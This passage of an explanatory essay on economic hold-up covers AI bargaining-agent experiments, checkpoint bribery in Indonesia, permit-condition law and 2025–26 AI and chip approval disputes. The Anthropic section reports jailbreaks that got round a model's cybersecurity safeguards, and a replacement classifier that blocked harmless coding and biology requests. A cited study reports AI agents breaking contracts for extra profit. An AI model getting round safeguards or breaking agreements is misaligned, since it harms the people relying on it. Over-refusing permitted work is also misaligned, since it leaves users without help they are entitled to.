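Buyers in these games never faced an adapted product without a binding option, so the results couldn't show whether the sellers were right to be pessimistic. The researchers therefore asked new buyer agents what they would pay for such a product, and none offered more than 1 for a product worth 22.

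In a further test, buyers first played the opening stage of the game themselves and were then told that the seller had adapted the product. GPT-6.1 Sol still offered almost nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 offered at least 8, enough to cover the seller's cost, in 11 of 64 cases with no contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. On average, adapting raised offers by no more than 1.43. Generous offers were less common with the option, whereas among people the option encouraged investment.

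Sellers didn't punish low offers either. The researchers told 768 seller agents that they had already adapted the product and that the buyer was offering either 1 or half of what the adaptation had cost. All of them accepted. One reasoned that the money was already spent and that rejecting the offer in a one-time deal would bring no future leverage. This is the opposite of the wounded pride that the reference-point theory relies on. The one faint sign of such pride came when agents didn't have to give reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 then rejected offers of 0, which costs the seller nothing, in 21 of 65 cases under the renegotiable option but in only 2 of 96 with no contract.

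### Were the agents just following instructions?

An agent told to maximise profit might act as theory predicts only because of that instruction, so Yao and colleagues left it out. They also removed the payoff formulas, the statement that the deal was a one-off and the request to give reasons. In some games the agents acted through software tools instead of written replies, and in others DeepSeek V4.1 Flash played against GPT-6.1 Sol. Every seller still adapted under the binding option.

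Across these games, 5,194 sellers decided whether to adapt under a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract, and only two adapted. One was a DeepSeek agent that expected the buyer to pay the full 22. It received 1 and lost 7. The other, a Claude agent, expected the buyer to use the option, but the buyer let it lapse and offered almost nothing.

The agents might also have learned from economics texts that options protect investment, without working out why. To check, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the seller would lose money by adapting even under a binding option. In one case the unadapted product was worth 17 to the buyer, the option price was 21 and adapting cost 30. Adapting would have secured the sale but lost the seller 9. Of the 185 sellers who faced such decisions, 184 didn't adapt. The other seller thought the parties would renegotiate the price, which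 the contract ruled out.

The strongest evidence that the agents responded to the incentives comes from games in which the seller named the final price. With no contract, a seller in these games could charge about 22 for an adapted product and earn 14 after costs, or charge about 10 for an unadapted one, and all 192 sellers adapted.

The renegotiable option then discouraged the adaptation it was meant to encourage. If the seller adapted the product, the buyer could still get it for 15, which left the seller with a profit of 7. If the seller didn't adapt it, the product wasn't worth 15 to the buyer, so the option would lapse and the seller could charge about 10. None of the 192 sellers adapted. A contract that protects an investor with little bargaining power can therefore harm one with a lot. Raising the option price to 20 should have solved the problem, since the seller would then earn 12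 by adapting.

### What the games left out

Each game was a single deal with a single final offer. The agents couldn't send each other messages, bargain over several rounds or build a reputation. Promises helped people in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiments, and reputation probably helped the wholesalers in Chennai, so AI agents might also invest more if they could make promises or expected to trade again.

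The comparison with people is also indirect. Hoppe and Schmitz's participants played in a different setting for their own money, whereas each AI agent acted for a company's sales or purchasing department. That role may have implied that the agent should maximise profit, even without an instruction to do so. A person hired to negotiate for a company might also have bargained harder than the participants did.

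In an experiment by Yang, people could appoint a delegate to bargain for them and choose how to reward the delegate. In theory, an investor should reward the delegate only for accepting offers that cover the investment, so that the other side must make such an offer to get a deal. Contracts of the kinds predicted appeared in only about 40% of cases, but when they did, people invested more and hold-up was rarer. A company could likewise instruct its AI seller to reject any price below 8. If the instruction is credible, the seller might get a better offer than one that accepts whatever is left.

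The binding option worked for the AI agents because the rules of the game prevented any other sale. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether companies could commit their agents to such a rule in practice. They cite *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), by Sajja and colleagues, in which AI agents wrote their own supply contracts. The agents agreed on efficient terms when uncertainty was low but often failed to when it was high, and they sometimes broke the contracts for extra profit.

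## What do officials demand from applicants who have already committed, and what may they lawfully demand?

In Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, a binding option protected sellers because it fixed the price before they invested. People who need an official's consent can rarely get that protection. No court will enforce a promise bought with a bribe, and *Eight Questions about Corruption* (Svensson 2005) points out that an official may take the money and then demand more for the same service. When officials attach lawful conditions to a permit, rules about which conditions they may impose protect the applicant.

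### Bribes on the road to Medan

The most direct measurements of what officials take come from Indonesia. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, had surveyors ride with truck drivers on 304 trips between the province of Aceh and the city of Medan, from November 2005 to July 2006. As far as the researchers could tell, officers at the checkpoints didn't realise surveyors were on board, since drivers usually travel with an assistant. The surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. Bribes and protection money came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of its cost, which was more than the driver and assistant earned.

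A driver has to get past every checkpoint to deliver the cargo, so each officer on the road has a kind of veto. Officers rarely pretended to be enforcing a rule, and they mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 checkpoint payments.

In Olken and Barron's model, officers near the end of the road charge more. Suppose a delivery is worth 100, there are two checkpoints, and the driver and each officer split whatever is at stake equally. If they can't agree, the officer seizes the cargo and neither gets anything. At the last checkpoint the full 100 is at stake, so the officer gets 50. At the earlier one, both sides know the driver will have to pay 50 later, so only 50 is at stake and the officer gets 25. The driver can't get that 25 back, so it doesn't reduce what the last officer can charge.

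To test this, Olken and Barron compared payments at the same checkpoint in the same month at different stages of a trip, rather than comparing the two ends of a road, because some checkpoints may be more expensive than others. They used trips in both directions, so a checkpoint just outside Medan came last for trucks going to the city and first for trucks leaving it. They also allowed for some trips being more expensive throughout.

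On the road between Meulaboh and Medan, where trucks passed 27 checkpoints on an average trip, payments rose by about 16% from the start of the trip to the end. This estimate is based on 4,190 payments, and the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The road between Banda Aceh and Medan showed no clear pattern. Payments there fell by an estimated similar amount, but that estimate is based on only 1,089 payments, and its margin of error is wide enough to include the rise on the Meulaboh road. Olken and Barron suggest that officers on the Banda Aceh road often couldn't tell how close a truck was to its destination, because the road passes through other cities where the truck might stop.

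### Was the increase a hold-up?

If officers had fixed their prices in advance, a driver's position on the road would make no difference to the payment. Drivers and officers haggled openly in only 13% of cases, but payments still seem to have reflected bargaining power. They were about 17% higher when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5% higher for each extra officer present. A gun at the next checkpoint made no difference to the payment at the current one, which counts against the possibility that guns were just more common on dangerous stretches, where drivers would pay more for security.

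Payments could still rise along the route for other reasons. A truck that leaves at its usual hour reaches the same checkpoint at different times of day depending on its direction, and officers may charge more at night. Olken and Barron adjusted for the hour when they studied how prices varied with cargo, but not in this comparison. Drivers also receive a fixed sum for expenses and keep what is left, so a driver who is nearly home with money to spare may argue less.

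The increase is also tiny compared with what the theory predicts if officers and drivers split the stakes equally, in which case each checkpoint would charge twice as much as the one before it. The actual rise implies that officers were getting about 0.5% of what was at stake, which Olken and Barron call a puzzle. The evidence is mixed on whether officers hold back because they expect to see the same drivers again. In the larger of two samples, drivers paid about 5% less per checkpoint for each extra trip they made per month. But officers protecting future income should have raised prices just before their checkpoints closed, and the researchers found no sign of that.

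The evidence that prices depend on the number of officers is stronger. After a peace agreement with separatist rebels, Indonesia withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh. Checkpoints on Aceh's part of the Meulaboh road fell from about 30 to between two and three. Officers in neighbouring North Sumatra, where there was no withdrawal, then charged more. Olken and Barron estimate that closing 80% of checkpoints cut drivers' total payments by only 51%. As in Hart and Moore's theory, each remaining officer could charge more because fewer others could stop the driver.

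Drivers could fix one of these prices in advance. Before leaving Medan for Banda Aceh, they could buy a dated coupon from a criminal organisation for about $16. The coupon let them pass one weigh station for another $5.50, however overloaded the truck was. This worked much like an option contract, although the sellers' wish to keep selling coupons, rather than a court, presumably enforced it.

All these figures come from trucking companies that agreed to cooperate, so they may not be typical of every truck on the two roads.

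### Which firms can refuse?

Firms differ in how much they stand to lose by refusing an official. *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* (Svensson, 2003) combines Ugandan firms' reports of the bribes they paid with their financial data. Over 80% of the firms said they needed to pay bribes. Among those that paid, bribes averaged about 8% of total costs.

Whether a firm paid bribes depended largely on how much power the rules gave officials over its business. The firms that paid nothing had kept their dealings with the public sector to a minimum, which has its own drawbacks. Among the firms that did pay, more profitable ones paid more, and those with better alternatives paid less. Svensson calls these factors "ability to pay" and "refusal power".

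The same is true of the 60/100/10 project. If its yield with consent rises from 100 to 140, the payment under an equal split rises from 45 to 65. The payment falls if a second office is willing to approve another use.

This fits a bargaining account of bribery but isn't specific evidence of hold-up, because a firm with good alternatives would also pay less if an official approached it before it had invested. Some of the most profitable firms may also have been profitable because of what their bribes bought. The analysis covers bribes reported by only about half of the firms surveyed, and people don't always report bribes accurately. When Olken and Barron interviewed truck drivers, the drivers reported bribes averaging more than twice what surveyors had observed.

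Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes a study of Vietnam that comes closer to showing cause and effect. Some costs of moving to another province don't depend on a firm's size, so a growing firm has more to gain from leaving, and officials would be expected to demand less for fear of losing it. Because local officials might themselves influence growth, the researchers predicted each industry's growth in a province from its growth elsewhere in the country. When an industry's employment in a province grew by 10%, bribes fell by about 0.2 percentage points as a share of revenue. The threat to leave could explain this, but officials may instead charge roughly fixed sums, which shrink as a share of revenue when a firm grows.

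Bribery can also accompany low investment for reasons other than hold-up. Birhanu and Gambardella found that firms in Africa and Latin America that paid bribes invested less in fixed assets. Their evidence fitted the explanation that firms focused on the short term prefer to bribe, while those focused on the long term prefer to invest. They also tested whether firms that bribed were avoiding assets that would expose them to further demands, and rejected that explanation.

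### American limits on permit conditions

An official who demands a new road instead of a bribe may be serving the public, but if either one costs 45, the investor in the 60/100/10 project loses 5. American law limits such demands through the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In four cases about building permits, the Supreme Court developed two tests. A condition must have a connection, or "essential nexus", to the harm the project would cause, and it must be roughly proportional to that harm.

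The connection test comes from *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). The Nollans wanted to replace a small beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission would allow this only if they let the public walk along their part of the beach. It argued that the new house would block the ocean view from the road. The Court accepted that the commission could protect the view, but reasoned that letting people walk along the beach would not help people on the road see the ocean. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that without a connection, the condition was "an out-and-out plan of extortion".

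The Nollans had sunk very little when they applied. They were leasing the property with an option to buy it, and the option required them to replace the bungalow. They built the house and bought the land while the case was still in the courts, without telling the commission.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of proportionality. Florence Dolan owned a plumbing and electrical supply store in Oregon and wanted to nearly double its size and pave the car park. She had already invested in the site and the business, though not in the expansion. The city would approve the project only if she gave up about a tenth of her land, partly for flood control along a creek and partly for a cycle path. Both demands were related to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger store attracts more traffic. But the city hadn't explained why flood control required public ownership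 of the land, and had said only that the path "could" offset some of the traffic. The Court held that a city must show, for the particular project, that its demand is related to the harm in both kind and extent, though it needn't calculate this precisely.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management Dist* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money. Coy Koontz bought 14.9 acres in Florida in 1972, before the state passed the laws that required him to get a permit (Justia, *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Mgmt. Dist*, 2013). In 1994 he asked to develop 3.7 acres and offered to protect the rest from development. The water district told him he could either build on a smaller area and give it an easement, a legal right over the rest of his land, or pay for improvements to district land several miles away (Quimbee, *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District*).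 He refused both, and the district denied the permit.

All nine justices agreed that the tests apply even when an official refuses a permit because the applicant has rejected a demand. The Court held five to four that the tests also cover demands for money, since officials could otherwise avoid them by asking for cash instead of land. The Court didn't decide whether the district had asked Koontz for too much.

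George Sheetz bought land in El Dorado County, California, in 2016, according to Housing First Minnesota's *United States Supreme Court Hands Down Ruling on Impact Fee Case* (2024). When he applied to put a small prefabricated house on it, the county charged him $23,420 for road improvements. Schwabe's *Sheetz v. Cnty. of El Dorado, California* (2024) explains that a California court upheld the fee because it was imposed by legislation, and the court thought the tests covered only conditions that officials set case by case. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that distinction in *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024).

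Justice Clarence Thomas had wanted to consider the issue since 1995, when the Court declined to review an Atlanta rule that made car park owners plant trees, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislative Exactions* (2024). But the Court's narrow ruling sent the remaining arguments back to the California courts and left open whether a fee for a whole class of buildings must fit each project as closely as a condition set for a single project.

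Of the four cases, *Sheetz* looks least like a hold-up. The county used a fee schedule that applied to all applicants, so an official couldn't raise the fee on learning that Sheetz had already bought the land. A scheduled fee may still be too high, but a buyer who checks the schedule first can offer less for the land.

### Leverage and sunk costs

The Court's reasoning for these tests applies even to applicants who have spent nothing. In *Koontz*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that permit applicants are especially vulnerable to coercion because the government can often deny a permit "worth far more than property it would like to take" (quoted by Water Atlas, a Florida website on local waters). In the 60/100/10 project, consent is worth 40 before the investor spends the 60, so an official could already use it to demand something unrelated.

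The tests still limit hold-up, because they tie the demand to the project's harm rather than to the applicant's position. A building adds the same wear to the roads, say 6, whether the official rules before or after construction, so a limit of 6 removes the official's reason to wait until the applicant has committed. The tests also require the official to justify the demand. This avoids much of the difficulty in the Fisher Body dispute, where historians have to work out whether a demand covered a cost or exploited a commitment.

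Enforcing the limit takes time, though. Koontz applied in 1994 and won in the Supreme Court in 2013, by which time his son had taken over the case. If a finished project loses 9 a day, an unlawful demand for 15 costs less than two days of litigation, so the investor will probably pay. Sheetz avoided this problem by paying under protest, getting his permit and then suing, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024). That works well for money, which a court can order a county to refund, but less well for a condition that changes the building.

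### The English rule

In England, developers often agree to what the law calls planning obligations, such as building affordable homes or paying for school places. Since 2010, regulations have allowed a planning authority to count an obligation as a reason for granting permission only if it is:

- necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms
- directly related to the development
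- fairly and reasonably related to it in scale and kind.

The last two requirements are close to the American tests. Necessity is a separate requirement, because an authority that would have approved the project without the obligation can't count it in the project's favour.

The English rule also restricts what developers can gain by making voluntary offers, though the law used to be looser. In the 1990s the supermarket chain Tesco offered £6.6 million for a new road in Witney, although its proposed store would have added only slightly to the traffic. In 1995 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that planners could consider an offer if it had some real connection to the project, and decide how much weight to give it.

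In *Wright v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019), a wind turbine's developer had promised 4% of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council had counted this in the project's favour. The UK Supreme Court held that the council shouldn't have, because the donation was unrelated to the use of the land and amounted to an attempt to buy permission. Nobody had demanded the money, but if a council may reward gifts, developers soon learn that they are expected to make them, even when no official asks.

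English developers who are refused permission can also appeal to a national inspectorate, which looks at the application afresh. It is something like a second office that could approve the project, though an appeal takes time too.

### Two conditions on one permit

Suppose a city must approve the 60/100/10 project before it can open. Extra traffic makes it necessary to upgrade a junction at a cost of 20, and the project accounts for 30% of that traffic. The city asks the investor for 6 towards the upgrade and 15 to repair the roof of a concert hall across town.

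| Condition | American tests | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 6 for the junction | Passes both | Passes if the project would be unacceptable without the upgrade |
| Pay all 20 for the junction | Connected, but probably out of proportion | Probably fails on scale |
| Pay 15 for the concert hall | Fails, as there is no connection | Fails, as it is neither necessary nor directly related |

Even before building, the investor would accept the city's two conditions, because they cost 21 and the project would bring in a net 40. After building, the investor would pay up to 90, so its agreement is poor evidence that a condition is fair. If the city can charge only for the junction, the investor makes 34 whether it seeks approval before or after building.

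The concert hall might be an excellent cause, and neither set of rules prevents the city from repairing it. But the city would have to raise the money from taxpayers generally, not from whoever happens to need a permit that year.

### Should officials be free to bargain?

If officials can only approve or refuse, they may have to refuse projects that conditions would make worthwhile. Suppose the 60/100/10 project would flood its neighbours and do 50 worth of damage. The damage exceeds the project's net gain of 40, so the city should refuse it as proposed. But drainage works costing 15 would reduce the damage to 5, leaving a combined net gain of 20. No standard list of conditions can cover every site, so someone has to be free to propose the drainage and adjust the permit.

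The same freedom can also prevent the gain it makes possible. Suppose the official may ask for anything and decides only after the investor has spent the 60. Even with the drainage, consent is worth 75 to the investor. If the official takes half of that for the concert hall, the investor loses 12.5 overall. An investor who expects this won't build, and the gain of 20 is lost, as it would be if the city had refused.

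Officials who can trade permits for unrelated benefits also have a reason to make the basic rules too strict. In a footnote to *Nollan*, Scalia predicted that they would adopt tough restrictions and then waive them in exchange for such benefits. Svensson similarly describes governments that create bad rules because officials can collect bribes from people trying to get round them.

The connection and proportionality tests allow the useful kind of bargaining. The city could require the drainage, and perhaps 5 to compensate the neighbours, because both relate to the flooding, but it couldn't also require the concert hall.

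Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Koontz*, worried that if any suggestion to an applicant could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious official might make no suggestions and simply refuse the permit. The applicant would then lose the chance to rescue the project with a better plan. Alito's opinion partly meets this concern, since it allows an official to propose several alternatives as long as at least one passes the tests. He also pointed out that courts in several large states had already applied similar tests to payments without the harm Kagan predicted. But court records are a poor guide to that harm, because an official who refuses a permit without suggesting anything gives the applicant no demand to challenge.

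## What have holders of approval rights obtained from AI and chip companies since 2025?

Since 2025, AI and chip companies have needed approvals worth billions of dollars, and they have mostly settled the terms in private. OpenAI needed a business partner and two state officials to accept its new structure. Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic needed the US government to let them sell products they had already made. By contrast, when a city attaches a condition to a building permit, a court can compare the demand with the harm the building would do.

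### OpenAI, Microsoft and two attorneys general

OpenAI started as a charity. It later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, and by 2025 it wanted to turn that subsidiary into a company with ordinary shares.

OpenAI had already taken money on the assumption that this would happen. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for it back if the change took more than two years. In April 2025 it received the first $10 billion of a round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It also signed contracts for far more computing power than its revenue could cover. Sam Altman, its chief executive, put these commitments at about $1.4 trillion in October 2025. Most of this was future spending and so not yet a sunk cost, but OpenAI couldn't carry out its plans without raising much more money.

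Microsoft had invested about $13 billion under contracts that gave it a share of the subsidiary's profits, and OpenAI couldn't replace those rights without Microsoft's consent. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee how charities use their assets, so they could also try to stop the change in court.

SoftBank's announcement of the deal included a deadline. If OpenAI hadn't restructured by December 31, 2025, the round could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion. Press reports gave different figures for the sum at risk because they counted different parts of the deal:

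| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | The whole second instalment, including money from co-investors |
| $22.5 billion | SoftBank's own part of the second instalment |
| $20 billion | The amount by which the round could shrink |
| $10 billion | The gap between SoftBank's own planned $30 billion and the reduced total of $20 billion |

OpenAI could have received up to $20 billion less if it had not met the condition, though SoftBank could have waived it.

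Microsoft faced no such deadline. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran to 2030. OpenAI also had a threat it could make, as its executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their final terms on October 28, 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier contract, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's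 access. The new terms require an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could buy from rivals without offering Microsoft the business first. It gave up any claim to OpenAI's consumer devices, and let OpenAI release some models openly and serve US national security agencies through other clouds. Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without the recent funding rounds, but those rounds diluted the other owners as well, so the fall to 27% wasn't a concession.

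Microsoft gained less than the $250 billion, because OpenAI gets computing in return. If Microsoft's terms were 5% worse for OpenAI than a rival's, for example, the concession would be worth $12.5 billion. The rights to later models are clearer evidence of a concession, though Microsoft may have received them in exchange for the rights it gave up.

The deadline probably strengthened Microsoft's position. But Microsoft held its veto before SoftBank invested, and OpenAI accepted the deadline knowing that. Microsoft also owned more than a quarter of the business, so it would have borne that share of any damage to OpenAI's value. Showing a hold-up would require knowing what Microsoft would have asked for before April 2025, which can't be determined from the published terms. Those terms look to me more like the result of hard bargaining between two partners who each wanted to change an old contract.

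The attorneys general obtained their biggest concession in May 2025, when OpenAI, after talks with both offices, dropped its plan to free the business from the charity's control. In October, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California announced further commitments. The charity would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. On safety and security, those directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The charity's safety committee could halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair would not sit on the company's board.

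Bonta also announced that OpenAI would stay in California. That commitment has less to do with protecting a charity's assets, although it keeps the company within reach of the office that supervises it. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave, so OpenAI may have offered to stay without Bonta demanding it.

None of this fits the term hold-up well, because the two officials would have had the same grounds for objecting if OpenAI had asked before raising any money, and nearly everything they obtained protected the charity. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

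### Nvidia, AMD and 15% of the revenue

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, and AMD did the same with the MI308. Both were relationship-specific investments, because customers who could buy better chips had little use for them. By April 2025 Nvidia held large stocks of the H20 and had ordered more from its suppliers.

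That month the government told both companies that they would need licences to sell these chips to China. According to Nvidia, officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it no longer needed. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD's charge was about $800 million. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its charge.

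In July, both companies said the government had assured them it would grant them licences. The licences came in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. The Financial Times then reported that both companies had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the chips in China. Trump told reporters he had asked Huang for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

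The percentage doesn't show whether this was a hold-up. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 50 to make. Before making it, Nvidia would pay at most 50 for a licence. Once the chip exists and has no other buyer, Nvidia would pay up to almost 100. A charge of 15 is well below both limits, so Nvidia might have agreed to it from the start.

The timing is better evidence of hold-up. The companies designed and built the chips when the rules let them sell without a licence. The government then required a licence and, four months later, set a price for it. Nobody had mentioned a price while the companies could still have put their money into other products. But the government had already tightened its chip rules in October 2023, so both companies knew it might do so again. It also gave a security reason for the licence requirement in April, and nothing public shows that it planned then to ask for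 money. Of the three cases, this still comes closest to hold-up in the economists' sense, at least for chips the companies had already made, since they could refuse the 15% price before making any more.

Lawyers objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for applying for or processing an export licence. The companies' agreement to pay is weak evidence that the terms were fair, as it is when an applicant agrees to terms after building. The companies also had little reason to sue, since keeping 85% of the revenue was better than getting none. The White House press secretary said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the deal.

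The revenue-sharing arrangement seems to have raised very little money from Nvidia. In a filing at the end of August, Nvidia told investors that US officials expected to receive 15% or more of the revenue from H20 sales but had published no regulation requiring it. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, and AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025. At 15%, Nvidia would have owed about $7.5 million and AMD about $59 million, but these calculations don't show that either company paid.

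In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200 and MI308, that enter the United States on their way to other countries. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because they come from Taiwan and a new licensing rule requires them to be tested in the United States first. Collecting the money as an import tariff makes it easier to defend against the objection that it is a tax on exports. The licensing rule also limited how many chips a company could sell to China relative to its American sales.

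### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests.

By then Anthropic had already paid to train the model. The company had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers had begun to use Fable 5, and Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

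A week earlier, Trump had asked developers in an executive order to let the government test their most advanced models before release. The process was voluntary, and the order ruled out using it to create a mandatory licence. The Commerce Department used export controls instead. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

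Anthropic's AI models stayed off for more than two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The delay also threatened Anthropic's share sale. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that investors would have to consider the risk of officials switching off the models again.

The government had less reason to hurry. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Delay benefits an approver in that position, and in Rubinstein's model the approver would get nearly all of what the two sides were dividing. But the official described the delay as a security measure, not as a way to get better terms.

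### The government's reasons

The government worried mainly that someone could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round the model's safeguards with unusual prompts. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

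Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If that risk was real, waiting for a full investigation could have been dangerous, because a foreign agency could have used the models while officials were still investigating.

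Officials also complained about how Anthropic had responded. One told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to pause the release before resorting to export controls. Another told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

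In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the department, does this kind of assessment.

### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, Anthropic objected to the evidence and the process, but didn't dispute that a government should be able to block dangerous models. It had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. The technique it had reviewed revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer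 could make its safeguards perfect, so recalling models for such narrow failures would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

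This conflicts with the claim that the workaround unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic's evidence is more specific, but the company had an interest in getting its product back. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That seems inconsistent with Kessler's testimony, though strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model with unusually dangerous abilities. A successful jailbreak can also be a warning that someone will find a worse one, even if this one did little harm.

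The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a list of countries, whereas his order covered foreign nationals in general. It also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it, since users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's code or the numbers that make it work. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough answers (a technique called distillation), though the export rules don't treat merely potential access to a technology as releasing it.

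Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23. Negotiating was faster than suing, and by that date Anthropic's engineers had spent more than a week in talks with officials.

### What Anthropic conceded

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick attached a list of the approved organisations to his letter, and Anthropic still needed a licence for everyone else. Officials lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

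By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passed those requests to a weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found coding more restricted and couldn't get answers to basic biology questions.

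Anthropic also made four promises about its future work with the government:

- to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

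It is hard to know how much of this was new. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it wrote that the promises reflected both that work and new proposals. An industry standard would also bind its competitors, so Anthropic may have wanted one anyway.

### Was the shutdown a hold-up?

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. If so, officials withdrew their consent three days after the company had acted on it, when their leverage was greatest. The new classifier dealt with Amazon's jailbreak technique, but some other promises, such as computing power for government research, went well beyond that.

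Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Critics could therefore see the order as punishment, but it was hold-up only if the government also used the shutdown to get something. The reported terms of the June deal didn't include the military uses that Anthropic had refused.

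The main argument against calling the restrictions hold-up is that the government learned of a possible defect only after the launch, so it couldn't have raised the problem earlier. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it resolved their security concerns. The officials lifted them within three weeks, and no report describes a demand for money.

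OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, offers a comparison because the government intervened before its release. OpenAI had planned to launch it to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. Officials could therefore delay a model even when its developer asked first, which suggests that their power over Anthropic didn't come only from the fact that Anthropic had already launched. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-5.6 and had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models.

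I think the security concern explains most of what happened to Anthropic, even if officials overestimated the danger. The launch made the shutdown more painful and probably made Anthropic quicker to make promises. That is some evidence that the sunk investment gave officials leverage, but it is much weaker than the evidence in the chip case.

### From a voluntary test to an approval

The government kept a role in later releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two people who said the administration had begun to choose which organisations got early access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies decide their timing and scope.

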